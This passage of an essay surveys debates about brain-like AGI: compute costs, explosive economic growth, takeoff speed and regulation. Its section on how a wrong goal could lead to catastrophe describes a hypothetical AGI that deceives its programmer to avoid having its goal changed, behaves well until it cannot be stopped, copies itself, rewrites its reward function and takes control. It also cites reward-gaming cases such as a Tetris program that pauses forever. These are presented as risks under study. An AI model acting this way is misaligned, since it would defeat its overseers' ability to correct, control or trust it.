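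A program doesn't have to fit inside a skull, and Byrnes expects somebody eventually to run a cortex-like algorithm a hundred times larger than the human cortex. He thinks the number of neurons limits how complicated an idea a person can hold in mind at once. People break more complicated ideas into pieces and consider them one at a time, and they may miss connections between the pieces. Comparisons between species loosely fit this view. According to *Two Subsystems*, the part of the brain consisting mostly of the cortex and striatum makes up 22% of brain volume in frogs, 51% in chickens, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in people. But nobody knows how much more intelligent a hundredfold increase in size would make a program.

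Finally, the developers would choose the program's goals. Brilliant people spend a lot of time on status and gossip, but a developer could write a reward function that makes a program more motivated by ideas and by finishing what it starts.

### The labour in a million chips

Suppose a company has a million chips as fast as an H100, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and gets half that speed in practice. Suppose also that a brain-like program needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to think at human speed (Carlsmith's median), that memory is not a constraint, and that the program works around the clock and gets as much done per hour as a person. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year.

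1,000,000 chips ÷ 2 chips per mind = 500,000 minds

500,000 minds × 8,760 hours a year ≈ 4.4 billion hours

4.4 billion hours ÷ 2,000 hours per employee ≈ 2.2 million employees

That is about 1.3% of the US labour force of 165 million. The same chips would do the work of 22 million people if Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is right, but only 22,000 at the top of Carlsmith's range. Running the minds faster wouldn't change the total amount of work. The company could run 5,000 minds at a hundred times human speed instead of 500,000 at normal speed, which might suit a research problem where each step depends on the last.

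Byrnes guesses that when brain-like AGI arrives, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-speed minds. Running 300 million would take 600 million H100s under the assumptions above, or 60 million using his own figure for the brain.

### The case for explosive growth

In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes argues that AGI fits neither of the economist's usual categories, labour and capital. When a country's population grows, people find new things for the extra workers to do, so wages need not fall. Factory goods usually get cheaper to make as the factory produces more and gains experience. There would always be more work for AGI, as with workers, and each additional AGI would cost less than the last, as with factory goods. Byrnes concludes that the price of AGI would never settle, because cheaper AGI would do more work, including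 making more AGI, which would lower the price further.

Byrnes cites as a precedent humanity, which grew from a few thousand individuals to 8 billion with an economy of about $80 trillion. Humans reproduce slowly, but a cyanobacterium can double in a day using sunlight and common materials. Byrnes compares a factory that builds copies of itself to this bacterium. The bacterium proves that rapid self-copying is physically possible, though chip factories are much harder to copy.

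One reader asked who would buy all this output, since AGIs don't want films or restaurant meals. Byrnes replied that AGIs could want to carry out projects, such as curing cancer, and would spend money on those, citing Jeff Bezos, who spends about $2 billion a year on rockets. Another reader objected that if all the big companies spent money this way without expecting a profit, their lenders and shareholders would face huge losses. Those losses would be a real problem for the companies' owners, but they wouldn't stop the factories from working.

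Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put numbers on the argument. They define explosive growth as a rise of more than 30% a year in world output, roughly ten times the usual rate in rich countries. One of their models leaves out technological progress altogether. The economy invests part of its output in machines and AI workers, which produce more output to invest. Growth exceeds 30% a year if:

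cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here, s is the share of output the economy invests. The estimated cost of an AI worker is about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that cost, the condition holds if s is at least 0.2, which is in line with past investment rates in Western countries.

The result depends heavily on the hardware estimate. In this model, growth is inversely proportional to the cost of an AI worker raised to the power 0.7. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, growth would drop to about 6% (10^0.7 ≈ 5), and at the top of Carlsmith's range it would be just over 1%. With Byrnes's estimate for the brain, it would be about 150%. These figures ignore the cost of replacing worn-out chips. The $15,000 covers computing and electricity, but not the robot body an AI plumber would need.

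New ideas would add to the effect. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate implying that doubling research effort in the US economy eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If an economy doubled both its AI workers and its machines, it would produce twice as much with the old methods and 2.5 times as much with the better ones. The extra output could fund a bigger expansion the next time, so the growth rate would keep rising. They think something like this happened for much of history, when more food supported more people, who had more ideas. It stopped once richer societies began to have fewer children, and AI workers could start it again.

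### What could hold growth back

Faster thinking doesn't speed up every step in production. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients. If AGI made the design instant, the drug would arrive after eight years instead of ten. More trials could run at once, but they would need more patients, and no single trial would finish sooner. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that are hardest to improve come to limit the whole economy.

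Land, energy and factories could cause similar delays, and governments could restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu take these objections seriously but complain that people who raise them rarely calculate how much growth would still be possible. They also doubt that regulation would last, because countries would have to keep cooperating while AI became cheaper to train and more tempting to use. They think it about as likely as not that widespread automation will lead to explosive growth this century.

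Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that change will be slower. They treat inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products as separate steps. Adoption depends on how quickly firms, habits and laws change. Factory owners took decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, and they expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising it.

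Unlike an electric motor, an AGI in Byrnes's sense could start a company around its own abilities and take customers from existing ones. It would still need permits, suppliers, buildings and people willing to deal with it. So the history of earlier technologies is a good guide to AI that people have to fit into their work, but less so to AI that can organise the work itself.

Byrnes adds that gross domestic product might not reflect even an enormous change. If AGI made wonderful things very cheaply while regulation kept housing and medicine expensive, most spending would still go on housing and medicine.

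### Jobs in 2026

Very capable AI has so far been hard to see in economic statistics, according to *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026). The essay compares this to a puzzle the economist Robert Solow described in 1987, when computers were widespread but their effects did not show up in productivity statistics.

The essay cites a February 2026 study by Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and other economists, which used surveys sponsored by central banks in four countries to examine AI's effects on firms. According to the essay, AI automates the routine part of office work but not the thinking, and it needs so much capital and energy that it may not be cheaper than a person.

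Byrnes would read a small effect as evidence that today's systems aren't AGI. If people still have to choose the tasks and coordinate the project, an employer can't replace them, however well AI does the rest of the work. Employment might then change very little until AI could do whole jobs, and change a lot soon afterwards. A small effect fits both readings, and AI has become much more capable since February. But a small effect is evidence against the assumption that an AI that passes expert-level tests can immediately do an expert's job.

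### Where motives come from

How a brain-like AGI used its abilities would depend on what it wanted. Byrnes thinks human wants begin with the reward signals that the steering subsystem, deep in the brain, sends to the learning regions. The steering subsystem has no access to what the cortex has learned. The genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a friend or a debt, so it can't connect a reward to them directly. The steering subsystem therefore has its own rough senses. In vision, for example, the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem, can pick out simple patterns while the visual cortex learns about everything else.

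An AGI would need some of these innate drives. An untrained program with no curiosity might never learn anything. Curiosity alone might not be enough, because the program could spend forever studying the patterns in clouds. It might also need a drive to pay attention to people and language. Byrnes thinks engineers could supply both drives fairly easily. Software can already tell whether a sound is human speech, for example.

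He doesn't think they would need to supply sympathy, guilt or a sense of fairness. He has known people he calls high-functioning sociopaths, who understood science, language and other people well enough to carry out elaborate plans. They could answer questions about honour correctly but weren't moved by it. They probably had some social instincts, since they were more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. But they are fairly good evidence that someone can be very capable without ordinary concern for others.

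Byrnes thinks researchers will probably learn to build powerful brain-like AGI while still unsure how to make it care about anyone. The circuits behind human kindness may be complicated, and a program could win praise and make money without them. Its programmers would reward it for something simple and useful, such as a better solar cell.

Jeff Hawkins, the advocate of a common cortical algorithm, holds a similar view of the brain but draws the opposite conclusion. He says a cortex by itself has no goals, any more than a map does, and that greed and the urge to survive come from older parts of the brain, which he doesn't propose to copy. Byrnes replies that a cortex with no goals wouldn't do anything useful, so its builders would have to attach a source of reward, and the safety of the whole system would depend on that source.

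In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that today's LLMs are mostly polite and helpful because they learned to imitate text written by people, who have social drives. He expects a brain-like AGI to learn from watching people without automatically copying them. He gives the example of a man called Ahmed queueing for ice cream. Most people who saw him would feel some pull to join in, or some judgement of him, but a learner with no social drives would learn only that queueing gets you ice cream. If Byrnes is right, the good behaviour of LLMs, which makes his fears seem far-fetched to many people, is weak evidence about how a brain-like AGI would behave. He thinks it may also become a poorer guide to how future LLMs will behave, as developers reward them more for succeeding and rely less on imitation.

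### How a wrong goal could lead to catastrophe

The argument that such a machine might kill everyone runs roughly as follows:

1. Programmers write the reward function as code, and the code rewards something slightly different from what they want.
2. The program comes to want roughly what the code rewards, even if it understands what its programmers meant.
3. Whatever it wants in the long run, it is more likely to get it with more money and computers, and with nobody able to switch it off.
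4. Since people would object, it has a reason to behave well until they can't stop it.
5. Enough capable copies could eventually take control and manage without people.

The first step is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once somebody optimises it. Byrnes collects examples in *The technical alignment problem*. In one story, a Soviet factory that earned a bonus for the number of shoes it made produced huge numbers of tiny ones. A program trained to stay alive in Tetris learned to pause the game forever. There are dozens of similar cases, so the first step is well supported, at least for programs that learn from rewards.

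Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from Scott Alexander. Aliens prove that they created us, then say they made a mistake and had meant us to eat our children. We would understand them and still refuse the correction. An AGI might likewise understand what its programmers intended and still refuse to adopt it.

The third step is called instrumental convergence. Suppose an AGI that wants to cure cancer sees its programmer open a laptop to give it a different goal. If it lets her, it will stop working on cancer and a cure will become less likely, so by its own standard it does better to trick her and carry on. It needn't value survival for its own sake, just as a sick old novelist may want to stay alive only to finish a book. This reasoning doesn't apply to a program that cares only about the next few minutes, but such a program would be of little use for founding companies or curing cancer.

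The last two steps require great competence, and nobody can test them safely. An early AGI would depend on people to run power stations and chip factories, so killing them would also shut down the AGI. Byrnes thinks this dependence might protect people for years rather than decades. He thinks that with enough chips already in place to run hundreds of millions of minds, AGIs could rebuild an economy after fairly little preparation. They would need to obtain or build robots without anyone interfering.

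### Copying human kindness

If kindness comes from innate drives, programmers might be able to write those drives into an AGI. Byrnes guesses that the human drives would take dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code, and he has spent years trying to work out what those drives are. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* concentrates on two. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that someone you admire thinks well of you, and over time it grows into pride in your own qualities, such as honesty.

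With Sympathy Reward alone, a superintelligence might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip to maximize their pleasure. Byrnes hopes that approval and pride would hold it back, as they do in people. But a program motivated mainly by approval could get it by deceiving people, or by altering their brains so that they adored it.

He also worries about whom the program would count as a friend. People recognise one another partly through innate responses to faces and voices, yet they still sometimes treat other people as less than human. An AGI might ignore human suffering, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People may also stay honest only because they could always get caught. If so, the same drives would not keep a machine honest if it were too powerful to fear anyone.

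Byrnes concluded that some people are honest mainly because they take pride in it, and that such pride could survive a great difference in power, but only if it developed in the right way. He favours starting with a strong dislike of confusion, which in people like him seems to turn into pride in telling the truth. He calls the scheme convoluted and admits it may not work. Still, it offers a reply to anyone who thinks machine kindness is impossible in principle, because humans are already kind to some degree.

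### Testing, correcting and defending

Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that alignment problems are mostly ordinary engineering challenges. He expects new capabilities to arrive much as earlier ones did, without making existing safety methods useless. Developers would find faults in weak versions and fix them before building stronger ones.

Byrnes accepts part of this. Because a brain-like AGI would keep learning, a bad result would change what it wanted next time, and it would correct most of its mistakes. That wouldn't help with irreversible actions, such as copying itself to another computer or rewriting its own reward function. A program that is penalized whenever its trainers catch it lying may also learn to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest, since both earn the same reward. The AGI would also keep changing after it had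 passed its tests. A supervisor checking one decision by an AGI that had spent six months building a company might have to learn most of what the AGI had learned.

Pope's argument is strongest if the early versions are weak enough to make clumsy attempts at deception that people can study. Byrnes is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because programmers will be able to write an AGI's drives directly, while evolution had no such control over what people ended up wanting. He also thinks a machine could care about how it behaves as well as the results, as a good friend does, and that this could weaken its drive for power.

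Other AIs could also defend people. Christiano suggests that well-behaved AIs could use up the opportunities a dangerous AI would need, for example by securing vulnerable computers and taking profitable openings in markets before it arrived. The dangerous AI would then have little to exploit and would face many capable opponents. Byrnes answers that a much cleverer AI could spot opportunities the defenders had missed, so they would help only if they were nearly as capable as the attacker. Whether they would be depends on how suddenly the most capable systems arrive. The defenders would also have to be trustworthy, which requires someone to have succeeded at least once in giving an AI good motives.

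### Whether the machines would matter morally

People might also wrong the machines. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, as a dog's do. Many philosophers tie this to the capacity to feel, especially to suffer. If a mind depends only on how its parts are organised, a program that works like a brain might feel something, and a reward function that copied human pain might make it suffer. If consciousness depends on being alive, as Seth thinks it may, the program might feel nothing however well it talked. Its behaviour wouldn't settle the matter, since developers could train it to claim or deny having feelings. Copying makes the uncertainty more serious, because a company that was wrong about one program could be wrong about a million copies of it. The uncertainty also complicates the safety measures, because most people would consider it terrible to test a person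 by deceiving them, rewrite what they want or switch them off.

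## Whether the change would be sudden or gradual

Well-behaved AIs would probably keep up with a dangerous one if AI improved in small steps that many developers could match, but not if one group's system overtook everything else within months. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from modest importance to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days.

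In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that takeoff will last two years at most, and possibly less than a week. He counts from when a new method first does something clearly relevant to AGI, such as useful intellectual work that LLMs can't do. Reaching that point may be very hard, but from there he expects superintelligence to require only 0 to 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, AI does millions of person-years of research over the same stretch.

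Byrnes expects brain-like learning algorithms to be about as prominent before the change begins as probabilistic programming is today. Probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty, wins on a few benchmarks and has some enthusiasts, but most people in AI ignore it. In the extreme case, a single training run could begin with a method this little-noticed and end with superintelligence.

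The resulting system wouldn't know everything. It might never have come across cryptocurrency, for example, but Byrnes thinks it could spend a day reading and experimenting and then understand the subject better than any human expert.

He also expects few people to use the new method before it reaches superintelligence, except perhaps in robotics. If training is cheap, developers won't need early customers to pay for more chips. An engineer could spend a month making a weak version much better instead of preparing it for release. Developers might also hold a version back to study it or because of ethical doubts. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world much like today's, though with better chips and LLMs.

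### Why the last stretch might be short

Byrnes expects a sudden change mainly because the new method would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, rather than by imitation. AlphaZero's designers spent most of their effort making a program that could reach the level of a skilled player at all. After that, it needed little besides more training to beat everyone. Byrnes thinks a program that reaches adult understanding by itself will likewise be able to keep improving.

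The comparison with AlphaZero is limited because a Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won, while a program studying medicine has to wait for experiments. A reader also pointed out that a brain-like program would still learn from people's books and conversations, even if it didn't imitate them. It might therefore learn quickly until it caught up with human knowledge, then more slowly once it had to discover things for itself.

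Byrnes's second reason is that he can't think of an obstacle that would make the takeoff gradual. Such an obstacle would have to allow the program to do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Speed, size and copying can't be that obstacle if they are easy to improve.

He also thinks neuroscientists have already done much of the remaining work, having published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. Once researchers understood in outline how the brain figures things out, they could look up the tricks they were missing. This would help only if the outline showed them which details matter. Greenblatt thinks such a rapid finish is possible but unlikely, at least before AIs can do AI research themselves.

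### Effort and difficulty

Bostrom describes takeoff with a rough formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort put into improving it ÷ difficulty of improving it

Progress can be fast either because a huge amount of work is done quickly or because little work is needed. Suppose the last stretch of research takes 3 million person-years, in line with *AI 2027*. Fifteen people would need 200,000 years, so a fast takeoff would require something like a million AIs doing research for three years. If the last stretch takes 30 person-years, the same 15 people would finish in two years without any help from AI.

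Byrnes's forecast doesn't require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the better version improves it again. Yudkowsky has put much more weight on it. Byrnes thinks it could happen too, but only near the end, because an AI that was excellent at AI research would already be excellent at most other things. Self-improvement would make an already short takeoff shorter.

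The formula shows that the forecast is coherent, but not that the difficulty is low. Byrnes bases that claim on his view that the brain's learning method is compact. But a method can be short to describe and still take years to work out, as Greenblatt's 30-page guide to LLMs illustrates.

### Weaker versions first

Greenblatt argues in a reply to Byrnes that a weaker version of any new method will come before the complete one. He thinks researchers will get part of the algorithm working before they find the most efficient form, and will make up for its faults with computing power. He therefore expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a very big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

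This also gives him an answer to Byrnes's question about what would slow things down. He expects a thousandfold gap in efficiency between early versions and the brain, which would take time to close. Meanwhile, developers could run short of chips, which the world can't produce quickly.

Another reader suggested that if the brain's method consists of about twenty separate innovations, a program with half of them might be an AGI that is extremely expensive to run, or one with the abilities of an unskilled worker. Someone else replied that engineers copying a finished machine don't retrace the steps of its invention. People developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. This is a fair point about copying the brain, but it applies less well to reinventing the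 brain's method, because researchers would probably keep the partial versions that performed best.

Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with LLMs. They could train a brain-like program to imitate far more human text than any person could read, which would make it useful earlier, while the rest of it was still weak. AI progress might then continue along its existing trend, perhaps speeding up.

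Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. Suppose Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand. Normally she would ask what he means. Byrnes thinks she would learn less if a module in her brain made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up. Greenblatt replied that researchers only have to find some way to benefit from the data, even if the brain's algorithm can't use it directly.

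Byrnes added that his forecast wouldn't be affected if the combination were no better than an LLM, since he starts counting only when the new method does something that LLMs can't. This makes the forecast easier to satisfy as LLMs improve. An LLM has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a new method would have to do a great deal to stand out, and would then have less far to go to reach superintelligence. The forecast of 30 person-years could turn out to be right even if LLMs had already changed the world gradually and profoundly.

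Byrnes and Greenblatt came close to agreeing on this when Byrnes compared LLMs to the Go programs that existed before AlphaGo, which played fairly well but not as well as the best people. Greenblatt answered that, by this analogy, LLMs would take over a substantial share of human work before the new method arrived. He thought that was very different from a lone machine in a basement surprising everyone.

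However, a few intermediate steps wouldn't reassure Byrnes. He thinks that even if mediocre AGIs spread around the world for five years, a much better system could still outbid, hack or defeat them all. Another stage or two would only change which jump was decisive. To prevent any AI from ever being in a position to take over, he thinks takeoff would have to be far more gradual than he finds plausible.

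### From skilled to superhuman at Go

Greenblatt uses Go to estimate how much extra computation it takes to go from human level to well beyond it. He measures skill in standard deviations from the average. On a bell curve, a player two standard deviations above average is better than about 98% of players, and one 4.5 above is roughly the best of 300,000.

One of Greenblatt's data points is a training run of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. Between hours 15 and 40, the program improved from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best, a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations for a little under three times the computation. The run may overstate how quickly skill grows with computation, because a larger version of the program seems to have needed more computation to reach the same levels. Greenblatt settles on an estimate of 2 to 4 standard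 deviations for every tenfold increase in computation.

He takes a skilled player to be 2 standard deviations above the middle, and a strongly superhuman program to be 7.5 above it, or 3 above the best human:

distance to cover = 7.5 − 2 = 5.5 standard deviations

at 4 per tenfold increase: 10^(5.5 ÷ 4) ≈ 24 times the computation

at 2 per tenfold increase: 10^(5.5 ÷ 2) ≈ 560 times the computation

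Greenblatt estimates that reaching the superhuman level would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power as reaching human level. How soon developers could get that much depends on how many chips the first human-level program needs. Byrnes expects ten H100s to train a program to adult human level in a couple of weeks. If the work can be spread over more chips, 300 to 3,000 of them would then reach the superhuman level in another couple of weeks, and a company could rent that many. But if the first human-level program needs one of the world's largest clusters, nobody could find 30 times as many chips, and the developers would have to wait for better hardware or better algorithms.

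Greenblatt expects broader abilities to improve more slowly than skill at Go. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives his estimate of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computation once AIs match top humans. At that rate, the 5.5 standard deviations would take about 38,000 times the computation. He bases this partly on exams that people also take, on which GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5. He thinks GPT-4 had the equivalent of 10 to 30 times as much computation. He also notes that the correlation between brain size and IQ suggests a faster rate, 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase. That might be the better guide for a brain-like program, but human brains vary so little in size that a tenfold increase is far outside the evidence.

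Greenblatt doesn't expect a slow takeoff either. His median guess is that in the first year after AIs fully automate research at a company, better software will improve AI as much as six tenfold increases in computation would. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, the total gain is 7.2 standard deviations, enough to take an AI from just below the best human experts to about 6 standard deviations above them. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about how much warning there would be before such a year, and about whether the gains would require work by AI researchers.

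### How often technologies jump

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, makes a more general case for gradual change. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would bring almost as much economic growth and military power as AGI would. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he traces most of the disagreement to what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He thinks weaker AI will already have transformed the world by then.

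Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate. History favours a slow takeoff, since AI Impacts found no case in the past 5,000 years in which output doubled over some period without having already doubled over a period four times as long. World output hasn't yet doubled in four years, so nobody can say whether a takeoff would be slow by this definition.

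Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone. He rejects the idea that growth has to speed up first, and if he is right, people would get no warning from economic statistics.

Gradual progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one beside it but the slope is still steep. Tom Davidson's model of AI progress has no sudden leap, yet it predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

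Other technologies give some idea of how common real leaps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measures a leap by how many years early it came. Suppose a machine's output was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new design now produces 800, it has delivered 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so it came 95 years early.

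AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put progress at least a century ahead of the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put message speeds about 2,000 years ahead. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one such leap, but AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain leaps, so the share among all technologies should be lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and estimated that about 4 would meet the same standard.

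Even in AI Impacts' sample, a trend had a large, clear leap only once every thousand years on average, or about a 2% chance in any 20 years. This low rate is a reason to doubt any particular forecast of a leap before looking at the argument for it.

In the study, the best chess programs never got more than ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. Neither did AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results for comparison. A new approach can evidently take over a field without a large leap in performance.

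Byrnes can point to nuclear weapons, which used a physical process that earlier explosives didn't, much as he thinks a new learning method would use principles that LLMs lack. But the study found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons gave more explosive power per dollar. Similarly, the first brain-like AGI might be far more capable than LLMs but too expensive for most people to run, which is roughly what Greenblatt expects.

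### Where the gains in LLMs came from

Evidence from LLMs might also help show how sudden the change would be. If LLMs progressed mostly through thousands of small improvements found over many years, a new method might also need years of refinement. If most of the gain came from a few ideas, researchers may get close to the best possible version of a new method quite soon after discovering it.

Published estimates seem to point to thousands of improvements. Epoch AI calculated that the computation needed to train an LLM to a fixed standard had halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would increase about 16,000-fold in seven years.

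In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, Byrnes argues that these numbers are misleading. He thinks the transformer brought a very large gain, and that a 2022 improvement in how developers divide computation between network size and data also helped. He thinks all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have combined to make training less than ten times more efficient. He attributes the rest to things like better data and adjustments to suit particular chips. The gains from those adjustments are limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

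He checks this against nanochat, a small LLM by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (adjustments to the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

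These are guesses that fit the total, and other guesses would fit it too.

The evidence about the transformer is more direct. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, companies gained more and more from one invention by training larger models, and Epoch's method counted these gains as steady algorithmic progress.

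Anson Ho, who worked on the original estimate, accepts much of this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He thinks better data and a few scale-dependent inventions probably explain most of the gain. But he warns that Gundlach's team ran small experiments and extended the results to models with about 100,000 times as much computation. His best guess for software progress of all kinds is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. One reader of Byrnes's post listed 15 recent techniques that Gundlach's team hadn't tested, and Byrnes raised his estimate after comments like this.

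Byrnes thinks this history slightly favours a sudden takeoff, but he calls such analogies weak evidence. He also expects two differences from LLMs to speed up the development of a brain-like method. It wouldn't need a huge stock of carefully prepared data that developers spend years improving, and it would need little computation, so they could test many ideas quickly. Both differences follow from his own account of the new method, so someone who rejects that account has no reason to expect them.

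The LSTM comparison also suggests how a leap could happen without Byrnes's cheap hardware. A method whose advantage grows with scale might look only modestly better in a university laboratory, but much better once a company ran it on a cluster built for LLMs. One reader of Knoche's essay on sample efficiency thought a company could fully scale up a new prototype within a year. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers spread about that quickly, becoming central to training every leading model during 2025.

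But self-improvement could be slower if the best new algorithms helped only in enormous training runs. Automated researchers could think of these algorithms quickly but would still have to wait for chips. Ho thinks this limit is plausible, though automated researchers might, in his view, find ways around it.

### What governments could monitor

The number of groups able to train a dangerous system matters as much for regulation as the speed of takeoff does. If Byrnes is right about hardware, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. A government that knew where every giant data centre was and what code it was running would be only slightly safer, because ten H100s are cheap and widely available, and Byrnes considers them almost impossible to track.

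He also doesn't expect governments to stop the research itself, because he thinks the important work is being done by people who test small models and publish the results online. He notes that the United States once put export restrictions on an algorithm, which failed to stop it from spreading before the courts struck them down. He worries that campaigns against LLMs help researchers who are trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful, since they can present their work as the safer alternative.

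Tests would offer only limited protection, because the program would keep learning after it had passed them. A developer could choose to go slowly, but only if it had a large lead over its rivals and kept the algorithm very secret. Byrnes thinks this might stretch the takeoff by months, but not by years. He therefore wants researchers to work out, while the method still looks irrelevant, how to give such a program good motives and how to test it in isolation.

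Knoche disagrees about the hardware. He thinks training an AGI is unlikely to take less than 1,000 times the computation that the best consumer graphics card can supply, and concludes that controls on computing power will remain useful. By itself, that minimum offers regulators little comfort. With the figures used earlier for an RTX 4090, a thousand such cards running flat out for a year would perform:

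1,000 × 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about an eighth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and many companies and universities could afford it. Knoche expects most ways of matching human sample efficiency to take more computation than today's leading systems use, which would keep training in large data centres. This is better support for his case for controls.

If Greenblatt is right, monitoring would work at first and then lose its value. The earliest powerful systems would need clusters too large to hide, which would give governments a year or more of warning. As the algorithms improved, smaller and smaller groups could train equally powerful systems. Even Knoche thinks a finished AGI might fit on a consumer graphics card, though it probably couldn't improve itself much there. In that case, data-centre inspectors could control who trained an AGI but not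 who ran a copy.

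## By what route, and how soon

Four kinds of research could produce a machine that matches the brain. Some neuroscientists and engineers try to work out how the brain learns and write that method as code. Some machine-learning researchers want to replace LLMs with something better and borrow from the brain only loosely. Other researchers map brains so that they can simulate them. The largest AI companies are building AI systems that could take over the research, whatever method it leads to.

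### Designing from neuroscience

Jeff Hawkins founded Numenta in 2005 to find out how the cortex works and use the answer in AI. Subutai Ahmad, Numenta's chief technology officer, says in the podcast by Burger and colleagues that nobody there expected the work to take as long as it has.

In their theory, each column of the cortex builds its own model of the world by combining input from a small patch of skin or retina with the location of that patch. Suppose several fingers touch an unseen object. One finger touches a curved edge, so its column narrows the object to a mug, a bowl or a vase. Another touches a handle, so its column narrows the object to a mug or a pan. The columns then combine these possibilities, which leaves only the mug.

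In January 2025, Numenta moved this work to a separate nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, led by the neuroscientist Viviane Clay with a team of seven. Their program, Monty, has learning modules that act as columns and exchange messages in a common format. In 2025 the team reported that Monty could recognise 77 household objects by moving a sensor over them. By the end of that year, it had also tried Monty on real robots and ultrasound, and had begun to model objects made of other objects. The project's goals for 2026 were to expand its community, build a platform and add capabilities (Thousand Brains Project, *2025/12 - 2026 and Beyond*, 2025).

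Monty can't hold a conversation or plan a project. Byrnes expects the right method to look unimpressive until shortly before it works, so Monty's modest abilities are only weak evidence against the theory, though a wrong theory would also produce modest programs.

Funding is also modest. The Gates Foundation gave Numenta $2.7 million in 2024 to develop the software, according to Semafor's *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard*. Governments spend far more on neuroscience, but mostly on measuring brains rather than designing learning programs. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Multi-Council Working Group (MCWG) Meeting* (2026) describes twelve new papers on the cell types of developing mouse, monkey and human brains, and eleven open calls for funding. Cell atlases like these, which Chen and Macosko relied on, don't show which learning rule the cells use.

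### Looking for a successor to LLMs

Much more money has gone to machine-learning researchers who doubt LLMs. After leaving Meta, Yann LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026. His method trains a network on video to predict a summary of what comes next rather than every pixel. In a film of a car driving past a tree, the summary can include where the car will be and leave out how each leaf will flutter, which nobody could predict.

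The best-known result comes from LeCun's former colleagues at Meta. In 2025 they trained a network called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then on about 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could then control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. Given a picture of the goal, it predicted the results of possible movements and chose the one whose predicted result was closest to the picture. It succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere.

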